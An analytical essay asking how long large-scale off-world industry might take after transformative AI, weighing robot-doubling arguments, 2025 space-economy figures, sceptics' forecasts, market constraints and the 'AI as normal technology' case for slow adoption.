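# Why large-scale space industry might take decades or centuries even after advanced AI

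## What is being estimated, and how small space industry is today

Space industry today consists of building, launching and using spacecraft. Almost all of this work happens on Earth, where factories make the rockets and satellites and customers use the satellites' services. Some researchers who study advanced AI expect that once machines can do most human work, robots will run mines, factories and power plants in orbit, on the Moon or on asteroids, and that this industry will eventually outgrow all industry on Earth. Some forecasters think this would take years from that point, while others think it would take decades or centuries, however capable the AI is.

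The question is how many years lie between transformative AI and large-scale space industry, and comparing the two camps requires defining both. Transformative AI means AI able to do most of the work people do, including research, at a cost that makes it worth using. A system that could design a lunar smelter but cost more than a team of engineers would change little. Off-world industry means production away from Earth, which excludes Earth-built satellites that serve customers on the ground. Large-scale space industry means off-world industry worth at least 1% of world output. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so the threshold is a little over $1 trillion a year. This threshold is arbitrary, and many forecasters use other milestones, but a handful of demonstration plants would not meet it.

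### The fast view

People who expect a short gap base their argument on robots that build robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. They measure growth by doubling time, which here means the time it takes for the world's stock of robots and other machines that do physical work to double. The most recent doubling of the robot stock took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think the first doublings would take about a year each with today's machinery and abundant AI to direct it.

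That figure comes from two estimates. The first is based on American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to a little under half of its physical capital. At that rate, machinery used only to make more machinery would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four. The second is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. A $100,000 robot that works day and night, at twice an average worker's pace, does about $240,000 of manual work a year and pays for itself in five months. New factories are expensive, especially when built in a hurry, which raises the estimate to a year or two. Savings on human mental work then bring it back to about one year. The note is not quite consistent, since its main text gives "on the order of a year" and its appendix ends with "a few years" for the real world.

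Growth would then speed up, since robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the stock would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled, and that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, like those of fruit fly populations. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the argument to space. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so if growth continued, industry in space could become far larger than industry on Earth. They concede that physical experiments and scarce equipment would slow technological progress, but they think a century of progress could still happen within a decade.

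According to *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), humanoid robots would have to grow by 73.5% a year from their 2025 stock to match human numbers by 2050. That means doubling every fifteen months for 25 years, which is close to the one-year doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar start from. Fast growth from a tiny base still takes a long time unless it accelerates, and the acceleration is the least certain part of the argument for an industrial explosion. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has defended the idea of such an explosion in a series of posts and in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Moorhouse (2026). The person who reposted the interview on a forum replied that Binder had shown an explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

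Advanced AI, the starting point for these estimates, may arrive soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Neither milestone is quite transformative AI, since AI would also have to be worth its cost, and much of the world's work is manual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives the first milestone a somewhat less than even chance of arriving in 2027. He also lists the time until an AI system has some capability separately from the time until it has some impact in the physical world. The dispute about space industry is mostly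 about how long the gap between the two will be.

### The space economy in 2025

An argument based on doubling times needs a starting size, and there is very little industry away from Earth today. Space Foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026), the fullest recent count, puts the world's space economy in 2025 at $686 billion, about 0.6% of world output and 12% more than in 2024. Commercial revenue made up $544.3 billion of this, and government budgets supplied nearly $141 billion, more than half of it from the United States.

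| Part of the space economy | 2025, $ billion | What the money buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation and timing services | 279.9 | Maps, fleet tracking and other services that rely on satellite signals |
| Government space budgets | 141 | Civil and military programmes |
| Ground stations and equipment | 139.8 | Receivers, dishes and terminals on Earth |
| Satellite television and radio | 72.8 | Broadcasts to homes and cars |
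| Satellite communications | 28.4 | Broadband, voice and data links |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 10.4 | Satellites from factories on Earth |
| Commercial launches | 6.2 | Rides to orbit |
| Earth observation | 4.3 | Images of Earth and analysis of them |
| Lunar activities | 0.36 | Landers and deliveries to the Moon |
| In-space servicing, assembly and manufacturing | 0.30 | Mostly longer lives for old satellites |

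The two largest commercial lines, navigation services and ground equipment, have little to do with manufacturing in orbit. Navigation companies build nearly all of their services on signals that governments broadcast free of charge. The biggest item under ground equipment is $103.6 billion of devices with satellite-navigation receivers, about 85% of them consumer electronics such as phones and watches. Buying such a phone therefore adds to the space economy on this count. The Space Foundation acknowledges that much of the commercial value comes from products and services on Earth.

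Only the bottom two rows come close to off-world industry, and both overstate its size. The $364 million for lunar activities is the combined revenue of three companies, Intuitive Machines, Firefly Aerospace and iSpace. It includes all of Firefly's $131.2 million, although the Blue Ghost lunar lander is only one of the company's programmes. Governments are still the main customers, and the landers come from Earth. The $304 million for servicing, assembly and manufacturing pays mainly for life extension, which is work done in space but produces no goods. A servicing craft attaches itself to an ageing communications satellite and takes over its propulsion.

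Even if the whole $304 million counted as off-world production, it would have to grow almost 4,000-fold, or about twelve doublings, to reach 1% of today's world output. At one doubling a year, that would take twelve years. The Space Foundation's report gives two figures for the sector's revenue growth in 2025. The chapter on the sector gives 42.9%, at which rate it would take about 23 years, and the overview gives 23%, at which rate it would take about 40. The dollar figures fit the higher rate. All these estimates hold world output constant and assume that a young industry can keep up its early growth for decades, which few do.

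### Goods from orbit

People have sold products made in space, but only in very small amounts. Lehigh University, whose engineers designed the process, says the first commercial product was a batch of microscopic plastic beads made on the space shuttle Challenger's first flight in 1983. On Earth, the beads would have sunk as they grew. In orbit they stayed suspended and grew into almost perfect spheres of almost equal size, which made them useful for measuring things under a microscope. NASA handed over 25 grams of beads for certification. A vial of 15 million beads cost $384, according to Factories in Space's *Perfect Spheres* (2018), an entry in an online catalogue of space manufacturing.

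Nearly four decades later, in June 2022, the American company Redwire announced that it had sold two grams of optical crystal, grown on the International Space Station, to a microscopy centre at Ohio State University. Redwire valued the crystal at about $2 million per kilogram, so the sale was worth roughly $4,000. The company called this the first sale on Earth of a material product from space, although the beads had been sold earlier.

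The most active company now is Varda Space Industries, which crystallises drug ingredients in small uncrewed capsules and brings them back to Earth. Gorman (2026) reports in *Varda's Prescription for Growth, From CEO Will Bruey* that a capsule due to land in South Australia on 4 December 2026 would be the company's fifth return of the year and its third in 30 days. Varda hopes to bring one back every month in 2028. But it has no space-made drug on the market. It expects to be ready for animal studies in 2028 or 2029, and it still needs to certify its spacecraft to the manufacturing standards that drug regulators require.

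In *New mission will test making cancer drugs in space*, Fitzpatrick (2026) calls commercial scale for space medicines "still a moonshot", and even reaching it might not put much industry in orbit. A Varda executive told Fitzpatrick that on missions like the latest one, the company makes "seed quantities" of crystal, which it then propagates on the ground. If that became the normal method, a valuable drug could depend on a few grams from space while nearly all of its production stayed on Earth.

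### Four sources of delay

Sceptics of the fast view doubt that capable AI would remove the obstacles between a few grams and a trillion dollars. They cite four.

- Adoption is slow because firms, households and governments must learn about a technology, reorganise around it and give up equipment that still works; economists call the process diffusion.
- Capital is hard to raise because an off-world plant would cost a great deal now and pay back late, if at all.
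- Regulation takes time because governments license launches, returns to Earth and the products themselves, through procedures that run at the pace of officials and courts.
- Physical testing takes time because engineers must run hardware in the real environment, often for years, before anyone can trust it to last.

Private investment in space fell from $18 billion in 2021 to $5.9 billion in 2024, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026), which links the fall to stiffer competition and difficulty turning space technology into profitable business. Varda, however, recently raised $251 million. Its first capsule launched in June 2023 and returned only in February 2024, after regulatory delays, according to Factories in Space's *Varda Space Industries*. Yet Varda's chief executive, Will Bruey, told Gorman that the company's own unfinished work, rather than the US drug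 regulator, is now holding up his timetable. This slightly favors the fast view, since abundant AI could presumably help with a company's backlog more easily than with a regulator's.

### Stated, inferred and conditional estimates

Very few people have published a prediction of when large-scale space industry will arrive. Much of the evidence therefore comes from forecasts of other things, which makes it easy to lose track of who has predicted what.

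A stated estimate is a date or duration for space industry that the source itself gives. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review repeats a forecast that the space economy could grow from $600 billion in 2024 to $1.8 trillion by 2035. Because this covers the whole space economy, including phones and television, the forecast could come true, and raise space to about 1% of world output, without any factories operating beyond Earth. The review lists manufacturing and mining in space among applications "over the horizon".

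An inferred estimate is one that a reader derives from a source about another subject. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), for example, contains a growth model that is not about space. In its worked example, physical work needs ten million times as much computation per hour of human labour as cognitive work does. The world's computing capacity starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. It reaches the 10²³ that cognitive work requires after about 11.5 years, and the 10³⁰ that physical work requires after about 92. Anyone who thinks space industry must wait for robots could infer a delay of about 80 years between AI that can do cognitive work and AI that can do physical work. But the delay depends on the assumed growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth in the computing power available for running AI at very roughly 2.5-fold a year, which would reduce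 the delay to less than 18 years in the same formula.

A conditional estimate assumes that AI has already reached some level of ability. For example, Forethought's one-year doubling time is an estimate of how fast robots might multiply once abundant AI can direct them, and it doesn't include a date for when that will be. Conditional estimates can also be stated or inferred. If somebody predicted a trillion-dollar lunar industry within twenty years of transformative AI, that estimate would be stated. A date for space industry that a reader derives from robot doubling times is inferred, and it depends on an assumption Davidson and Hadshar never make, that robots would multiply about as fast off the Earth as on it.

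## What sceptics have said about dates

The clearest dates for the slow view come from Muir (2025), *Five technological achievements! (That we won't see any time soon.)*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber. Muir ruled out asteroid mining before 2050 and doubted that anyone would make meaningful use of asteroid resources this century. He argued that it is very hard to reach an asteroid and bring anything back, and that nobody has yet found anything on one that would be worth the trip.

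Muir wants a Pluto orbiter and says he would pay more tax for it, so his doubts don't come from a dislike of space. But he spent only a few sentences on asteroid mining, and his post does not mention AI. His dates are estimates that seem to assume technology will develop at roughly its usual pace. With transformative AI, capable robots might make the trip to an asteroid much easier, which would weaken one of his two reasons for doubt, but they would not affect the other, that asteroids contain nothing valuable.

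### Sceptics of settlement

The best-known sceptical books are about people living in space rather than industry. *A City on Mars* began as a hopeful book, but Kelly and Zach Weinersmith changed their thesis about two years into the research. Much of their case concerns the human body. Zach Weinersmith said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that astronauts lose about 1% of the density of some bones each month, that nobody has stayed in space for longer than 437 days at a stretch, and that nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in low gravity. Settlers would also need sealed greenhouses that could feed them indefinitely, and the time trees take to grow limits how quickly experiments on those can be done.

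None of this would delay robots. Even if families do not live on Mars for another century, automated factories could be running on the Moon in thirty years, so forecasts of settlement dates are weak evidence about when space industry will develop.

Weinersmith also thinks that asteroid mining, lunar mining and solar power from orbit are all unprofitable. An interviewer asked him whether space resources would become much more economic over the next several decades, and he said no. He thinks Starship, the very large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, would solve only one of a long chain of problems. He did not extend this scepticism to the far future, and was happy to accept the idea of a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, in 10,000 years.

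Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, goes further. In *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, a summary of his book *More Everything Forever*, he writes that a million people will not live on Mars "anytime remotely soon, if ever", citing low gravity, radiation, the lack of air and poisonous soil. In the book, he states flatly, "We aren't leaving the Earth". The reviewer in The Space Review's *More Everything Forever* (2025) quoted that statement and disputed it, arguing that Becker confuses what nobody can do now with what nobody will ever do, as if someone in 1925 had declared a modern fighter jet impossible. In Splice Today's *Facing Space-Based Reality* (2025), Kenneth Silber found Becker's account of the obstacles persuasive but drew a milder conclusion. He thinks large settlements will not come on any timescale that people can plan for today. Silber's conclusion fits the evidence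 better, since radiation and bad soil are reasons to expect great expense and long delay but do not show that settlement is impossible.

Becker's forecast is of little use for the period after transformative AI, because he doesn't expect transformative AI. In a podcast interview, The Nerd Reich's *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, he said there was essentially no reason to expect a singularity, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, anytime soon or possibly ever. Readers who disagree with him about AI can use only his point that Mars would be an unpleasant place to live.

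### Economists and engineers

Robin Hanson, an economist, has come closest to saying what would have to change. In *We Colonize The Sun First*, Hanson (2020) named three conditions that keep economic activity on Earth. Firms and workers gain a great deal from being near one another. People spend only a few percent of their income on energy and raw materials, which are most of what space has to offer. And human bodies are fragile and suited to Earth. While all three conditions hold, he expects activity beyond Earth to remain a small fraction of the economy. He expects that to change eventually, partly because of "ems", human minds copied into computers. Econlib (2008), an economics site, had earlier quoted his prediction that people would colonise Antarctica and the oceans long before space, since both are gentler and have plenty of sunlight and materials.

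The economist Weinzierl is more optimistic than the sceptics. In *Expanding economic activity in space may offer a solution to secular stagnation*, Weinzierl (2023) presents space as a possible cure for a long spell of weak growth, which is what "secular stagnation" means. He hopes that space will add to demand over the next two decades and later raise productivity as an endless frontier.

The most detailed commercial case against space industry comes from Casey Handmer, a physicist who was working at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory when he first made it. Handmer (2018), in *Unpopular opinions in space*, argued that no commodity in space could be sold on Earth at a profit. But he had just written a book, *How to Industrialize Mars*, and in a talk based on it he hoped that a Martian city of a million people could become self-sufficient after 50 to 100 years of transport and building. *Are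 there commercial uses of deep space*, an online essay, quotes him as saying that industry with human crews would need "many many decades" and a few dozen miracles to earn even a modest return.

Other sceptics have been vaguer about timing. IEEE Spectrum's *Space-based Solar Power* (2024) dismissed power stations in orbit as science fiction "for the foreseeable future". Experts told S&P Global that metals from space were unlikely to flood markets on Earth any time soon. After a NASA probe returned asteroid rubble to Earth, a commodities columnist wrote in The Japan Times (2023) that the mission had brought commercial mining no closer.

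The table lists the sceptical forecasts. "None" in the fourth column means that a forecast assumes no great advance in AI. The inferred entries all come from forecasts about settlement.

| Source | Prediction | Horizon | AI assumed | Stated or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muir | No asteroid mining | By 2050 | None | Stated |
| Muir | Probably no meaningful use of asteroid resources | This century | None | Stated |
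| Zach Weinersmith, on 80,000 Hours | Space resources will not become much more economic | Next several decades | None | Stated |
| Becker | No million people on Mars | Not soon, perhaps never | None; he rejects superintelligence | Inferred |
| Silber, in Splice Today | No large settlements | Beyond any timescale people can plan for | None | Inferred |
| Hanson, 2020 | Off-Earth activity stays a small share of the economy | Until his three conditions change; no date | None; human-level AI could end it | Stated |
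| Hanson, in Econlib, 2008 | People colonise Antarctica and the oceans first | "Long before" space; no date | None | Inferred |
| Handmer, in *How to Industrialize Mars* | A self-sufficient Mars city of a million | 50–100 years of building | Modest | Inferred |
| Handmer, in *Are there commercial uses of deep space* | A modest return on industry with human crews | Many decades at best | None | Stated |
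| IEEE Spectrum | No solar power from orbit | Foreseeable future | None | Stated |
| S&P Global's experts | No flood of space metals on Earth | Not any time soon | None | Stated |

None of these forecasts is measured from the arrival of transformative AI. Only Hanson and Weinersmith discuss how human-level AI might change their conclusions, and neither gives a date for that case. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect slow adoption to hold back AI's effects, take very capable AI seriously, as do the economists who have forecast growth under it, but they all write about the economy as a whole. Anyone who quotes "not this century" as an estimate of the delay after transformative AI is therefore adding an assumption that Muir did not make.

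### The missing market

The sceptics' reasons may still hold even if their dates are wrong. Their most common reason is that nothing anyone could make or mine off the Earth has a large paying market.

Handmer deliberately assumed low future prices of $1,000 a kilogram to send cargo to the Moon and $10,000 a kilogram to bring it back. Shipping a container halfway round the world costs about $0.10 a kilogram, so freight for a lunar product would cost 100,000 times as much as for an ordinary import. He could not think of any material valuable enough to justify that.

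Freight costs alone, however, do not rule out bringing precious metals back from space. At $10,000 a kilogram, the trip home costs $10 a gram. A price list from a later post by Handmer, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, puts gold at $56 a gram and platinum at $60. At Handmer's prices, half a tonne of gold bars would cost $5 million to bring home and sell for $28 million. Weinersmith, by contrast, likes to repeat another writer's remark that gold bars lying on the Moon would not be worth collecting. That was true of the Apollo programme, which spent hundreds of billions of dollars in today's money and brought back less than half a tonne of rock.

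Metals in space would have to be extracted, so the argument depends on the cost of extraction and the size of the market. Weinersmith points out that asteroids are mostly loose heaps of rubble. Some are richer than Earth's crust in platinum and similar metals, but they are not made of them, and only about a dozen of the promising ones come near enough to Earth at a convenient speed. Many refining methods also depend on gravity. A mining company would have to solve all of these problems to compete with mines on Earth.

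Handmer argues that industry uses the rarest metals in such small amounts that a big new supply would make the price collapse. The history of aluminium weakens this argument. The metal was precious until chemists found a cheap way to refine it in the 1880s. The price then collapsed, people found thousands of uses for it, and the industry is now far larger than when the metal was rare. Cheap platinum might find new buyers too, but the company that opened the first asteroid mine would have to repay its investors from sales at the new, lower price.

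The threshold for large-scale space industry is 1% of world output, or $1.15 trillion a year. The world's mines produce about 3,600 tonnes of gold a year, worth roughly $200 billion at $56 a gram. An asteroid company that replaced every gold mine on Earth would reach less than a fifth of the threshold, even if the price of gold didn't change.

Products without weight avoid the freight problem. Information is the great success, as Handmer acknowledges. Power is the other candidate, since a satellite could beam it down as microwaves. But Handmer estimates that sunlight in orbit is only about three times as good as at the best sites on Earth, and thinks transmission losses would use up most of the advantage. Weinersmith allows ten times as much power per unit of area, but notes that a panel weighs about 20 kilograms and launch costs about $2,000 a kilogram. Launching one panel would therefore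 cost about $40,000, much more than putting it in a desert.

### What cheap robots would change

Handmer wrote in 2018 that labour costs about a million times less on Earth than in space. One of his rules was that self-replicating robots do not exist, so advanced industry in space would need thousands to millions of people. He reasoned that modern industry depends on about a million kinds of specialist, and that the countries that can make nearly everything for themselves mostly have very large populations. According to Weinersmith, Handmer would accept no fewer than 100,000 people for an independent Mars settlement with a great deal of help from robots. IEEE Spectrum also gave the lack of robots that could build an orbital power station as one of its reasons for doubt.

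Transformative AI and good robots would remove most of this. Software could hold the knowledge of a million specialists, and developers could copy it at little cost. Robots need no air, food or schools. Their owners would still have to ship or build the specialists' machines, which is a large task, but they would no longer need to send a million people. The fragility of human bodies, one of Hanson's three conditions, would no longer matter much.

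The lack of a market is a harder obstacle to remove, because cheap robots would work on Earth too. Weinersmith made this point when 80,000 Hours asked him about AI. He admitted that rapid change could prove parts of the book wrong, and said he no longer felt able to predict even five years of AI progress. But he said that if settling Mars has to wait until everyone has the equivalent of 100 robot butlers, going there becomes an aesthetic choice, and he would probably stay at home with his orchard.

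His reasoning applies just as well to a mine. Robots that could dig platinum out of an asteroid cheaply could also work deep or poor ores on Earth that no company mines today. They would also make rockets cheaper, perhaps much cheaper. Suppose they cut the price of returning cargo from the Moon by a factor of 100, to $100 a kilogram. That would still be 1,000 times the current price of container shipping, which robots would presumably cut too. Cheap labour lowers costs in both places, and Earth keeps its advantages of air, water, nearby suppliers and short distances. So the missing-market argument still holds with cheap robots, at least for goods that people can also get from the ground on Earth.

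The argument may not hold if growth is very fast. Hanson's second condition was that energy and materials take only a small share of spending. If robots supplied the labour, that share could rise a lot, and Earth's supply of sunlight is limited. A commenter on the forum post *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics* reckoned that energy use could double about ten more times before people were using most of the sunlight that reaches Earth. At the present rate of one doubling every few decades, that would take a few centuries, though the commenter expected growth to speed up. If energy use instead doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar think the stock of robots might at first, it would take ten years. This inferred estimate is crude, because voters would surely object to solar panels on every field long before the tenth doubling. Such objections could send industry into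 space sooner. Weinersmith allows that very strict environmental rules on Earth might make asteroids attractive, though he thinks a planet with such rules would be very different from ours.

Computing looks like the most promising market today. Handmer (2026), in *How to build a lunar mass driver*, is much keener on space business than he was in 2018. He still thinks very few products made in space could earn money on Earth. But Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, took in more than $10 billion last year, and he expects AI computation in orbit to follow the same model on a larger scale, because satellites can send the results down by radio.

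This would not necessarily create industry away from Earth, because factories on the ground could make the satellites, and Handmer's figures suggest that for a long time they would. At a launch price of $500 a kilogram, launch makes up 5% of the cost of putting an AI satellite into service. A mass driver, an electromagnetic track that would throw cargo off the Moon without rocket fuel, could save at most that 5%, and it would be expensive to build. Lunar factories would make sense only if demand outgrew what rockets could lift from Earth. Handmer estimates that one Starship could carry satellites with 15 megawatts of solar power, so launching a terawatt of capacity a year would take about 67,000 launches, or one every eight minutes. He thinks that is feasible, and that lunar industry would have to operate on an even larger scale. By then, launch companies could be earning roughly a trillion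 dollars a year with all the factories still on Earth.

SpaceX nevertheless hopes to make the Moon a manufacturing site, as Fortune's *Pure insanity* (2026) reported in August. Matthews, an engineer who spent nine years at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and seven at SpaceX, told the magazine that the factories would be fully robotic and that rockets would carry them up in pieces for assembly on the surface. He also described two hazards the robots would have to cope with: sharp, electrically charged dust that settles on solar panels, and temperature swings from about minus 300 degrees Fahrenheit to above boiling, which can expose a single machine to both extremes at once.

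### Space industry as its own customer

Defenders of space industry respond to the lack of a market by arguing that the customers need not be on Earth. The experts who spoke to S&P Global expected miners to start with water on the Moon and on asteroids, which they could turn into rocket fuel. A company selling fuel on the Moon would compete with fuel from Earth, which would cost $1,000 a kilogram delivered on Handmer's assumptions. That price is much easier to beat than prices on the world metals market. But Handmer thought it would probably cost less to import water from Earth than to extract it on the Moon. In a comment on Muir's post, a reader named Brett argued that cheap launches make asteroids easier to reach but also make it cheaper to send materials up from Earth, which weakens the case for mining asteroids.

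Fuel sales also depend on traffic, which somebody has to pay for. The Space Review's *Why a business case for Mars settlement is not required* accepts that a Mars settlement has no reasonable prospect of exporting much physical material to Earth in the near future, and argues that it could go ahead without exports. That may be right, but then the settlers, a government or a very rich person would have to pay for it.

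A better version of the reply relies on robots that build robots. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2018) suggested that a robotic economy with the untapped minerals and energy of the solar system could double its equipment in months, and perhaps in weeks or days. Such an economy could become enormous before it shipped anything to Earth. It could even pass the 1% threshold, because machines that a firm builds for its own use count as investment in national accounts, and so as part of output.

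This version lacks a reason for anyone to start. The first machines have to come from Earth, where their owners could put them to work instead. If robots can double their numbers every year in Nevada, an investor gains nothing by sending them to the Moon, where they would multiply no faster and would have to cope with dust, freight and long repairs. The choice changes when Earth begins to run short of energy or sites, or when investors can see that coming and want to be early. On this reasoning, private space industry would mostly follow an industrial explosion on Earth, and the lag would depend on how quickly the explosion reached its limits.

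Governments could move sooner for reasons other than profit. Handmer notes that rich countries already pay for space programmes for prestige and domestic expertise. Weinersmith describes a stronger motive, competition for scarce lunar sites. Perhaps a few hundred acres of the Moon have both near-constant sunlight and ice nearby, and under the American reading of space law, whoever arrives first may use up the ice without owning the ground. Two rival powers with cheap robots might each build there early, at a loss, to avoid being second. That could produce lunar bases within a few years of transformative AI, though a base built to hold a crater rim would be far smaller than a trillion-dollar industry.

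### The missing estimates

Like the sceptics, most optimists have not worked out how long space industry would take with very capable AI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes this complaint in its July 2026 essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates*. The essay quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI systems to invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it had automated AI research. But how soon spacecraft like these would arrive also depends on how hard they are to develop, and almost nobody has tried to work that out for Dyson spheres or similar technologies.

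Epoch AI proposes that some people should do so in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. The essay's example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward.
2. State what the AI can do, how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical machines they control. One might assume, for instance, that each can replace a remote human worker and needs one high-end AI chip to run.
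3. Estimate how long that workforce would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

The essay also explains why existing work doesn't fill the gap. Forecasts of economic growth are little help in predicting when a particular machine will exist. Davidson and Hadshar use comparisons with fruit flies to suggest how fast robots might multiply. These comparisons show that physical things can double within days, but Epoch AI considers them weak evidence about AI. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg came closer to filling the gap. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. The only public work Epoch AI could think of that adds explicit assumptions about AI is by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system that an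 economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double within weeks. Energy is a large part of what space industry would need, but a lunar factory would also have to make motors, bearings and chips.

One objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI responds by estimating what a weaker system could do. If a billion AI workers, each as good as the best human experts, could build something within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This gives an upper limit on the time a superintelligence would need, but no lower limit. If the weaker workforce would need fifty years for a lunar factory, a smarter one might need only five.

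Another objection is that engineering on paper never predicts anything. Epoch AI replies with two successes, which it admits it selected. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they were used. Both men were right about what was possible, but neither success was a forecast of when it would happen, and Epoch AI concedes that showing a plausible path is easier than dating it. The third step of its essay requires a date. To estimate how long a lunar factory would take, someone would have to estimate how many designs would fail on the surface and how long each failure would take to appear, and calculations like Tsiolkovsky's don't help with that.

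## The argument that adoption, not capability, sets the pace

Even if a research team worked through Epoch AI's three steps and found that a billion AI workers could design a lunar factory within two years, people would still have to pay for the factory, supply it, permit it and trust it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the best-known argument that this takes decades however good the AI gets. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to follow the same course, not because they expect its effects to be small.

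### From invention to widespread use

Kapoor and Narayanan split technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, which for a disruptive technology can mean reorganising firms and rewriting laws. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and a later adaptation in which organisations, laws and customs change.

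Every stage has its own speed limits. At the invention stage, researchers concentrate on popular ideas. For decades, for example, they neglected neural networks, which nearly all current AI uses. Kapoor and Narayanan put little weight on this limit because they think the rest of their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Innovation is slow because a product has to be reliable as well as capable. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, where losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and the new data improved the software again. But that loop took more than two decades, because a mistake could kill someone and developers had to keep each step small. Organisations add to the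 delay because their staff never write down much of what they know. An AI system has to learn it on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm.

For the same reason, Kapoor and Narayanan distrust benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan believe that the gap between tests and real use has led people to overestimate both how good AI is and how fast it is improving. This part of the essay has held up worst. In 2025 they described AI's effect on real software engineering as modest, but Narayanan has since acknowledged that AI writes close to all of the code at many companies.

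Diffusion then depends on how fast people change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Generative AI took two years to reach 40% of adults, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this comparison may overstate how much faster AI is spreading, because computers were expensive and their buyers may have used them for many more hours. Organisations change even more slowly than individuals. Factory owners, for example, took nearly four decades to benefit much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories.

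The stages also depend on one another. Products improve through use, and those improvements lead more people to use them, so a sudden advance in AI methods speeds up only one part of the loop.

### Where mistakes are costly

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as which defendants will commit another crime. Most of these tools relied on simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none used the methods behind today's chatbots.

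Hospitals learned why caution makes sense when they tried a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was an excellent clue in the test data but useless on a ward, because by then the doctor had made the diagnosis.

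This is good evidence that testing before release misses important errors. It is weaker evidence about the period after transformative AI, because a capable AI reviewer would probably have spotted the mistake in the list of inputs. Much of the lag in the essay's examples came from AI that was not very good, and that lag should shrink as AI improves.

Air traffic control, discussed in the follow-up *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is a better example. Controllers still work with mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. Engineers have long known how to build something better. The delay comes from institutions that struggle to coordinate and reform, so better engineers, human or artificial, would not remove it.

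Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from this that transformative effects will take decades. They call that their median outcome but don't assign probabilities to it.

### Fast capabilities, slow change

In the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they would expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, and that disappointment with one new model should not persuade people of their view. They also distinguished deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

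Software has since provided a test of this argument, because AI can now write nearly all the code for many teams. In a note about an automation chart from the AI company Anthropic, Narayanan recalled that many people had expected this capability to make software output explode and programmers obsolete. He reports that these teams ship software moderately faster but still need people, and that it remains unclear whether users are getting better software.

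That result fits the thesis, but it is early. Electric motors would have failed the same test after a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the adoption data are mixed. People have taken up AI at unprecedented speed, which suggests low barriers to adoption. The lack of an economy-wide effect could mean firms are integrating AI slowly, or it could be the flat start of a "J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before the gains appear in the statistics.

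Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the clearest recent statement of this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to matter more than capabilities in setting the pace.

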